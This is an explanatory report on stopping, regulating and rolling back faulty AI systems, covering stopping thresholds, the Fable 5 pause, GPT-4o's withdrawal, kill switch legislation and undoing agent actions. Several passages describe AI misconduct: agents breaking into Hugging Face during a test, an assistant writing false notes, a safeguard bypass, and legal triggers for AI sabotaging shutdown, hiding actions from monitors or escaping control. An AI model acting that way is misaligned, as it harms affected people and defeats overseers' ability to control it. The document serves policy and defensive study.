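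Operators can easily overestimate *p*. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's conversations goes wrong, and a monitor flags half of the bad conversations and 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 50 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is bad is 50 out of 1,049, or just under 5%.

Whether a 5% chance that the alarm is real justifies acting depends on the airline's options. Suppose that on a holiday weekend a full shutdown would cost $100,000 in extra staff and stranded passengers, and would avoid $500,000 of harm if the alarm is real. Disconnecting only the refund tool would cost $10,000 but avoid only $300,000 of harm, because the assistant could still cancel bookings and write false notes. The full shutdown is worth its cost if the chance that the alarm is real is above 20%, and the partial one if it is above about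 3.3%. The table gives the expected gain from each, compared with doing nothing.

| Chance the alarm is real | Disconnect the refund tool | Shut down the assistant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$4,000 | −$90,000 | Do nothing yet |
| 5% | +$5,000 | −$75,000 | Disconnect the tool |
| 30% | +$80,000 | +$50,000 | Disconnect the tool |
| 60% | +$170,000 | +$200,000 | Shut down |

Because the airline can disconnect the tool without shutting down the whole system, it can act on a single alarm. Without that option, staff would have to keep investigating until they were at least 20% sure, while the refunds continued. The option also raises the threshold for a full shutdown from 20% to 45%, because between those levels a shutdown is better than doing nothing but worse than disconnecting the tool.

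The calculation assumes that whoever decides whether to stop the system counts everybody's losses. An airline that ignored its passengers' missed flights might put *H* at $80,000. A shutdown costing $100,000 would then look like a mistake even if the alarm were certainly real. An official who can order a shutdown without paying for it has the opposite bias and may stop a system on weak evidence.

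Estimates of *H* are imprecise, and for the gravest failures they are very loose. If a shutdown costs $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the threshold for shutting down is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. Severity scales are a cruder substitute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a method of bypassing safeguards on four things: how much it lets a user do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

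### What makes stopping expensive

Most of *C* comes from people having arranged their work around the system. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to pick out the most urgent scans, and it has the same fault in both. In the first, radiologists can still sort the queue by hand, so a shutdown would only slow the night's work. The second has cut its night staff because the model does the sorting, so there may be nobody to take over, and a patient with a brain hemorrhage could wait until morning. The second hospital therefore has good reason to wait for stronger evidence before shutting the model down, but its patients are exposed to the fault in the meantime.

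A fallback therefore makes a shutdown less disruptive and also lets the operator act earlier. If the airline kept enough trained staff on call to reduce the cost of a full shutdown from $100,000 to $25,000, its threshold for shutting down would fall from 20% to 5%. But it would have to pay those staff every holiday weekend, even when nothing went wrong, which is why fallbacks are so often missing.

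The US Department of War drew this lesson after a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." The department had several months to switch, but an organization that gets no warning of a shutdown can switch as quickly only if it has already tested its instructions, tools and checks with another model.

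Companies that sell AI also lose customers and reputation when they withdraw a model. Two interruptions, one ordered by a government and one chosen by a developer, give some idea of how these losses occur in practice.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the government imposed export controls on both, then lifted them on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

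Ordinary users lost the newest model but kept all of Anthropic's others. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have had time to depend on it. The same order a year later would probably have done far more damage. The Mythos 5 partners may have lost more, because they were using the model to find and fix security flaws. The government let some American organizations use it again on June 26, but other partners, including those abroad, waited longer.

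The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. In its prospectus, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that similar measures could bring "significant reputational harm" but does not estimate the cost of the June interruption. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated the effect on Anthropic's planned stock market listing. When the controls ended, its pessimistic estimate of the company's value recovered from about $627 billion toward $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's guesses, but they suggest that a repeat was a greater risk to investors than the 18-day interruption itself.

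By Anthropic's account, the interruption prevented very little. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Removing Fable 5 therefore does little to stop an attacker who can use another model.

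Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and on June 12 the government could not have been sure of it. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass had given general access to those abilities, *H* would have been very large. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but it weakened as test results lowered *p* and *H* and the disruption to users, *C*, accumulated.

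Anthropic's new filter, which ended the interruption, is a partial restriction that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, but this is much less disruptive for users than losing the model. If it had existed on June 12, a shutdown might not have been needed. A narrow restriction can be used in an emergency only if someone has already built the means to apply it. The government's order was also partial at first, but it became total because there was no nationality check.

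### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The company was replacing an old product, not responding to a safety alarm. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), and users had grown used to it.

Users protested at once. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 #Keep4o posts from nine days that August. About 13% described depending on the model for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion. Many people objected mainly to having no choice, and Lai argues that this turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts were all in English, on one platform,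 and came from only 381 accounts, so they show what upset the protesters but not how many other users felt the same.

OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that some customers had canceled, but nobody has published a figure for the lost revenue. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

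Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and it let business customers keep the model in their customized assistants until April 3. By the February retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Six months of overlap had greatly reduced the number of people affected, though Wu found that those who remained still objected strongly.

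A developer responding to a dangerous fault could not offer six months of overlap and would face something like the August reaction. The people most attached to the model might also be the ones it was harming. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If reliance is the harm, then *H* and *C* grow together, and an abrupt stop hurts the users it is supposed to protect. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) makes the related argument that authorities have a limited period in which to control such a model's behavior before attachment becomes widespread.

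OpenAI tried a partial restriction in this case. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This protected some users and was less disruptive than removing the model, but Wu reports that it became another grievance among users.

### RAND's rehearsals of a national emergency

Governments would face a harder version of this decision if rogue AI agents were attacking essential services. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months, starting in spring 2025. About 50 people, 17 of them current or former US government officials, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

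Each exercise lasted two hours and had two rounds. In the first, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Not knowing who was responsible was the main obstacle in the first round. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. The question was bound to dominate because RAND's designers had withheld the culprit's identity, but real investigators may know just as little, as Hugging Face did for a week.

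The players also wanted to know:

- which systems were most at risk, and whether the government could shut those down without shutting down everything;
- what an emergency shutdown would do to the economy and to daily life;
- whether more attacks were coming, which would incline them toward more aggressive action;
- how to work with the companies that owned the equipment, some of which might be foreign.

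They had no prepared plan that covered any of this. Smith and colleagues did not time the decisions, so we can't tell from the exercises how many hours each gap would add. But the exercises suggest that officials with the authority to act would spend much of a crisis gathering information that somebody could have collected beforehand.

Players made the most progress on what they called no-regret options, which made sense whoever was to blame. These included isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. In the stopping rule, such measures have a low *C* and a useful *H* under every explanation, so officials can take them before they finish tracing the cause. Players in all four groups also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

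Players learned the culprit's identity in the second round, but many thought the agents had spread too far for any effective response. This supports the engineers' view that the main problem in some failures is the lack of a way to switch the system off, although RAND wrote the scenario to be that severe.

### A switch that is too easy to use

In two of the exercises, players worried about the shutdown switches. Building them into many kinds of networked product would create security risks, since an attacker might learn to use them. It would also raise questions about civil rights, since a government could use them to turn off a harmless robot because it dislikes the owner.

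In June, Anthropic argued that bypasses as narrow as the one reported turn up for every model, and that companies would practically have to stop releasing new models if each bypass justified a recall. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

False alarms are a more common danger. The airline's monitor produced 999 false alarms for every 50 real alarms. If each one shut the assistant down, passengers would stop using it, and staff would soon find a way to silence the monitor. A malicious user who worked out what triggered the alarm could shut the assistant down whenever they liked.

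One remedy is to make narrow, reversible actions easy and broad ones harder. The airline might let any responder disconnect the refund tool but require a second person to approve a full shutdown. If finding that person takes 20 minutes, the delay costs about $667 at the original rate of $2,000 an hour, which is small compared with the $100,000 cost of a needless shutdown it might prevent. For the agent that causes $100,000 of damage a minute by corrupting records, the same delay would cost $2 million, so the airline would do better to let one person, or a program, stop it at once.

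## Legal powers to order a stop or a repair

The airline can decide who may stop its refund agent. But if it hesitates while the damage spreads to people outside the company, someone else may need the power to make it act. As of early December 2026, the United States, California and Britain have no statute written for that purpose. The European Union has one, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Even without such a statute, the US government has stopped a model by using export controls.

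| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Who could order a stop, and when | How a company could object | What happens after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Homeland Security, after a "covered incident" | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | The company saves evidence and tells users; the department audits |
| US export controls | In force, used in June 2026 | Commerce Department, on national-security grounds | Very limited court review | Depends on the terms for lifting the controls |
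| California's recommendations | No bill yet | The state, in an emergency | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities, when a system poses a risk | National courts | The provider may have to repair the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission, over serious risks | EU courts | The provider may have to reduce the risk |
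| United Kingdom | No specific power | Nobody, short of general emergency powers | | |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days from enactment to write the rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore have to comply three months before they see the guidance.

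The bill covers a company if the computing used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at current US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year by offering the system to others. The airline would be exempt, although the developer of its model might not be.

Both tests can exclude a model for reasons unrelated to its capability. Suppose an hour on one AI chip rents for $2, so that $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price falls to $1, the same money buys 100 million, and a model that took 60 million drops below the threshold without becoming any less capable. The revenue test could miss a new model altogether, since a model released in June earned nothing the year before. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could correct both problems if it noticed them.

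Homeland Security could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
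- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the clause on deaths and economic damage sets a minimum level of harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the power is for systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", but a model that hid one harmless action from a monitor would also qualify. The airline's assistant lost only about $352,000, but a determined official might argue that it qualified because it was pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

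In another respect the trigger is too narrow. If researchers found that a model on sale could help an amateur design a pathogen, but nobody had yet used it that way, there would probably be no covered incident and so no ground for an order. Officials need less certainty to justify a stop when the possible harm is graver. The bill mentions acting on a "credible risk" only in a list of measures that the department must consider when it writes the rules. These measures include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", using the same term as O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper.

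Before issuing an order, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto it. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no conditions for returning the model to service.

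The bill does cover some of the work that follows a stop. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's activity records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check by audit or inspection and report to Congress. These steps should help investigators trace the fault, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to repair the model, reverse its actions or pay its victims. It also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, so a victim in Hugging Face's position might never see a report that identified its attacker.

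Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. If a model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, the fine for defying an order would be smaller than the revenue lost by obeying it. The department could fine a company only after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, so in an emergency it would probably rely more on its power to have the attorney general seek a court order.

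### A poor fit with the July incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and supporters often connect the bill to the break-in. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain why the bill fits the case badly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill concerns systems that a company offers to others. The intrusion began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

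The department could still argue that the agents' activity was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that had broken into another company's servers were no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" that way. Even if the department won that point, it might have authority only over GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model behind about 5% of the agents. Congress could close this gap fairly easily by covering any system that affects computers outside the developer's control, even during a test.

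In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

Competing bills have made no more progress. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals with no timetable for a vote: Kennedy's, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senator Rand Paul then blocked Kennedy's attempt at quick passage, according to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), a headline that leaves out the House bill. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns oversight of advanced AI more generally. As introduced, it would bar states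 from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 would instead let states keep stricter laws, as would a testing and disclosure bill that Lieu is drafting.

### Export controls as an off switch

Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic, and in practice the order stopped two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over advanced AI on national-security grounds but no coherent rules on when to use it or what standard to apply.

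A company has little recourse against an export-control decision, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The Kill Switch Act's appeal, though rushed, would give companies more recourse. Export controls are also poorly suited to correcting mistakes. They govern who may receive a technology, so they would be of little use against a faulty system that an American company runs for American customers.

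### California

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome to AI companies, while states have kept passing them. California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not let the state order a shutdown. A California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, whereas an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them to keep that ability.

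Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. On September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which revived the kill switch idea, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order called for recommendations, and five days later he named four people to advise on them. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

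The state published the recommendations on November 18. They would require developers to have a verified way to shut down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power is meant for when a company refuses to contain the system itself. This limit is sensible because the company's staff usually know best how to stop their own system. But an official would need a way to tell whether a company is refusing or still investigating, as OpenAI was for several hours on July 19.

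The state would also license independent auditors, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An official considering a shutdown would want evidence from an auditor who did not feel that pressure.

Another recommendation would cut the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day, so it would have met either deadline. If the law had required a report of the agents' message board after the June 27 alert, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack, and a 48-hour deadline on June 29, ten days before the first action that Hugging Face later reconstructed. But the responders saw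 no need even to stop the test, so they would probably not have thought to report the message board to the state, however short the deadline.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". They will have to decide who can issue an order, what evidence that person needs and where a company can appeal. The state's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents carried out. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is too slow to stop an agent.

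### The European Union's product rules

The EU's AI Act treats a faulty system much like a faulty product. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also warn the businesses that use it. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and some critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The airline's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

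When a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority can set the provider a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days, to correct, withdraw or recall it. The provider must deal with every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Companies can challenge these decisions in national courts.

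The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule could have caused difficulty for OpenAI's responders in July, who were wiping and reinstalling machines within hours.

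Together, these duties come closer to a full correction than anything in the American proposals, because an authority can demand a repair. But they do not apply yet. For listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they moved it from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The postponement gives companies time to prepare, but it leaves hospitals and job applicants to rely on older laws until then.

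Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the fine in the EU's courts. A fine of 3% of revenue could deter a very large company more than a fixed daily sum would.

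### Britain looks for an international agreement

In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposed power to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. Ministers can still make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. They might cover shutting down a data center, but officials would have to work out the details during the emergency.

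The British government now aims for an international agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Such principles would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown until countries wrote them into their own laws.

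### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Supporters of a shutdown power want the rules settled before the next emergency. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu calls for "clear authority and process", and Moran argues that people must remain able to control the technology they build. Their best evidence is probably the June order to Anthropic, which suggests that a worried government will find some way to stop a model even without a suitable law. A statute would at least specify which official is responsible and where the company can appeal. The public may also expect action. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused.

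Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who can give the order. It lets the secretary choose what to shut off, within the limits of proportionality. It is weakest on evidence, because it requires the secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred without specifying how sure the secretary must be. A better law might let the secretary suspend one account on little evidence but require much more to shut down a service that hospitals use.

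Feldgoise and colleagues point out that officials would also have to know whom to order. In July, nobody knew that until a week after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, so even if Homeland Security had already held its new power, it would have had no company to send the order to. It might have done more good by collecting reports from both companies and noticing that they matched.

Critics fear abuse as well as error. A secretary could stop a company's main product because of a political quarrel, and the company would lose customers long before a court ruled. The bill provides for appeals and reports to Congress, but the secretary would judge petitions against the secretary's own order, and Congress would hear about the order only afterwards. A short expiry date, as in Britain's emergency law, would be a stronger safeguard. If an order lapsed after a week unless a judge renewed it,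 the government could still act within minutes but would soon have to justify the order to someone independent.

Others expect the switch itself to cause harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes that case in its title. A CyberScoop commentary describes mandatory switches as a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s. The government would have kept copies of the keys needed to read users' messages.

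The comparison is less persuasive for the bill as written. Homeland Security would hold no key and would have to tell the company to stop its own system. Any company that hosts a model can already stop it, so the law would add little for an attacker to exploit. The objection is stronger against switches built into chips, where someone who stole a signing key or blocked the permission messages could affect thousands of customers. It also applies if regulators insist on a direct connection to the company's controls so that they can act when the company refuses. Congress could avoid much of the danger by leaving the technical controls with the companies, but the government would then depend on their cooperation.

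Damage to essential services is harder to rule out. The bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the emergency clause does not repeat that requirement. The bill also does not require the hospital or the power company to keep a fallback, so a lawful, well-founded order could still hurt people if there is none.

### Copies beyond the border

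A national order can have worldwide effects when one company controls every copy, as Anthropic did in June. The same order would have little effect on a published model, because people running downloaded copies in other countries have no duty to obey a US official. The US government could tell an American website to remove the file but could not make a foreign one remove it.

The Kill Switch Act barely addresses systems whose weights are public or that run abroad. It covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only publishes its weights may not be covered. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but bringing such a company under the law would not enable it to shut down copies that other people run. The bill would let officials investigate abroad only as far as "applicable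 law" allows, and they would need a foreign government's help to seize a server or compel a witness there.

EU rules apply to anyone who supplies the European market, including foreign companies. The EU can therefore order an American or Chinese developer to withdraw a product from Europe and fine it if it refuses, but it can't make the developer's customers in Brazil stop using the product. A developer with no sales, staff or property in Europe could also ignore the fine.

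Authorities would need many separate orders to stop copies in many countries. If a harmful model were running in 20 countries, and each government independently had a 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all 20 would do so would be about 12%. An agreement could raise both probabilities if it gave each government the same legal power and a contact who answers at night, and committed each to act on another country's evidence. Governments would still have to find the copies, and some countries might refuse to join.

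## Reversing what the system has already done

Even if every government acted in time and every copy of the airline's agent stopped, passengers would still have the refunds it wrongly paid them, and the bookings it canceled would still be gone. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not help either. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring an agent's configuration cannot undo its irreversible external actions. Somebody has to deal with each effect where it now is, often in someone else's computer system.

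How much people can repair depends on the action. An action is reversible if people can put things back exactly as they were. It is compensable if a further action can make up for it with acceptable expense and effort, and irreversible if nothing can. Moving a passenger to another seat on a half-empty plane is reversible. A wrong refund is compensable, because the airline can ask for the money back. Emailing one passenger's passport details to another is irreversible, because the airline can't make the recipient forget them.

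| Effect | Usual kind | What people can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed record | Reversible, if someone saved the old value | Write the old value back | Decisions that people made using the wrong value |
| Created account | Reversible, if nobody has used it | Delete it | Anything the account did or gave access to |
| Deleted data | Reversible with a separate backup, otherwise irreversible | Restore the backup | A gap covering the time since the backup |
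| Payment | Compensable | Ask for the money back | Fees, and money the recipient has spent |
| Sent message | Irreversible | Send a correction | What the reader learned or did |
| Published code | Irreversible once someone downloads it | Remove it and warn users | Installed copies |
| Text used to train another model | Irreversible for that model | Remove the text and train again | Copies of the model already in use |

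Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition and neither of the others.

An action that is easy to undo in one program can be impossible to undo in another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. This variation makes it hard to label actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which change something, and provisionally labeled 115 of those 203 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed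 148 of the catalogue's labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. The catalogue suggests that irreversible tools are common, but its count of them is uncertain.

### How to roll back an agent

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. If an agent has acted on the outside world, rollback also requires compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the ones that can't be erased. This method comes from databases, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces it to a design called a saga, which breaks a long job into small steps and gives each step an operation that can undo its side effects.

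For an agent, it works roughly like this:

1. **Save the state.** Before the agent changes or deletes anything, the software around it saves a copy. *Parallax* (2026) would require this before every destructive action.
2. **Log every outside action.** The entry records what the agent asked for, the old value, the other system's reference number and the action that would offset it.
3. **Hold back what nobody can undo.** The software described by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, keeps irreversible actions waiting until the rest of the task is settled. If the task fails first, they never happen.
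4. **Restore the saved state** in the systems the operator controls, once staff have found a fault and stopped the agent.
5. **Run the compensating actions in reverse order**, starting with the agent's latest action.
6. **Check the result** against the other parties' records.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the airline's assistant reserves a seat on a new flight, charges the fare difference and issues a ticket. To undo this, staff void the ticket, return the money and then release the seat. If they released the seat first, the passenger would briefly hold a valid ticket for a seat that someone else could buy. Actions have a clear reverse order only if they happened one at a time, so the agent in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) has to wait for each outside request to finish before it sends the next.

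Before starting the rollback, staff should also check that the passenger's original seat is still free. If the airline has sold it, even a rollback that works correctly could leave the passenger without a flight.

### Where rollback fails

Often the system has kept no record of how to undo its actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and fewer still could undo effects on outside systems. Developers cannot easily add rollback after an incident, because the software has to record how to undo each action when the agent takes it.

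A log can also be wrong about whether something happened. Suppose an agent asks a payment company to charge a customer, the charge goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in 12 simulated business tasks. The agents completed about 84% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they succeeded in only 47% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicate effects in 53% of runs. The main study used two small open-weight models, but a follow-up with commercial models found the same gap.

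A well-known remedy is to put a unique key on each request so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat. In Sah and colleagues' tests, this eliminated duplicates at the three services that checked the keys. Across all 12 tasks, though, the duplicate rate fell only to 45%, because most of the services ignored the keys. An operator cannot fix this alone. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that saving a record of the request on the agent's side does not make the other company's system check for duplicates.

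Rollback can also destroy good work that people did after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second edit in all eight tests. Removing only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file for a person to sort out. In a similar database test, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared it with the saved state would not have detected the loss.

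AI agents often fail to repair errors made during a task. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and asked 12 models to carry on from just after each one. The best model made a complete recovery in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when the researchers described the error and how to repair it. This measure is strict because the model had to fix the error, finish the task and, in some tasks, tell the user. At least 15 of the errors were impossible to fix. But measuring only whether the agent finished the task can be badly misleading. In one set of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

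### A thousand wrong orders

Suppose an online shop's agent misreads a notice about a delayed delivery. At 9 a.m. it switches 1,000 orders from a $60 kettle to a $45 one, refunds each customer $15 and emails them about the change. The warehouse ships 50 of these orders an hour. At 2 p.m. a customer complains, and staff stop the agent and hold the remaining parcels.

The quickest repair would be to restore the whole database from a copy made just before 9 a.m. This would correct all 1,000 orders within minutes, but the shop would lose every order placed since then, along with its record of what it had shipped and refunded. The database would list 250 kettles as unshipped when they had already gone out, so the warehouse would send 250 more. It would also ship to people who had canceled.

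So staff use the agent's log to find the orders it changed. They could not do this from the orders alone, because another 60 customers had chosen the cheaper kettle for themselves. Then they sort the orders by what has happened since:

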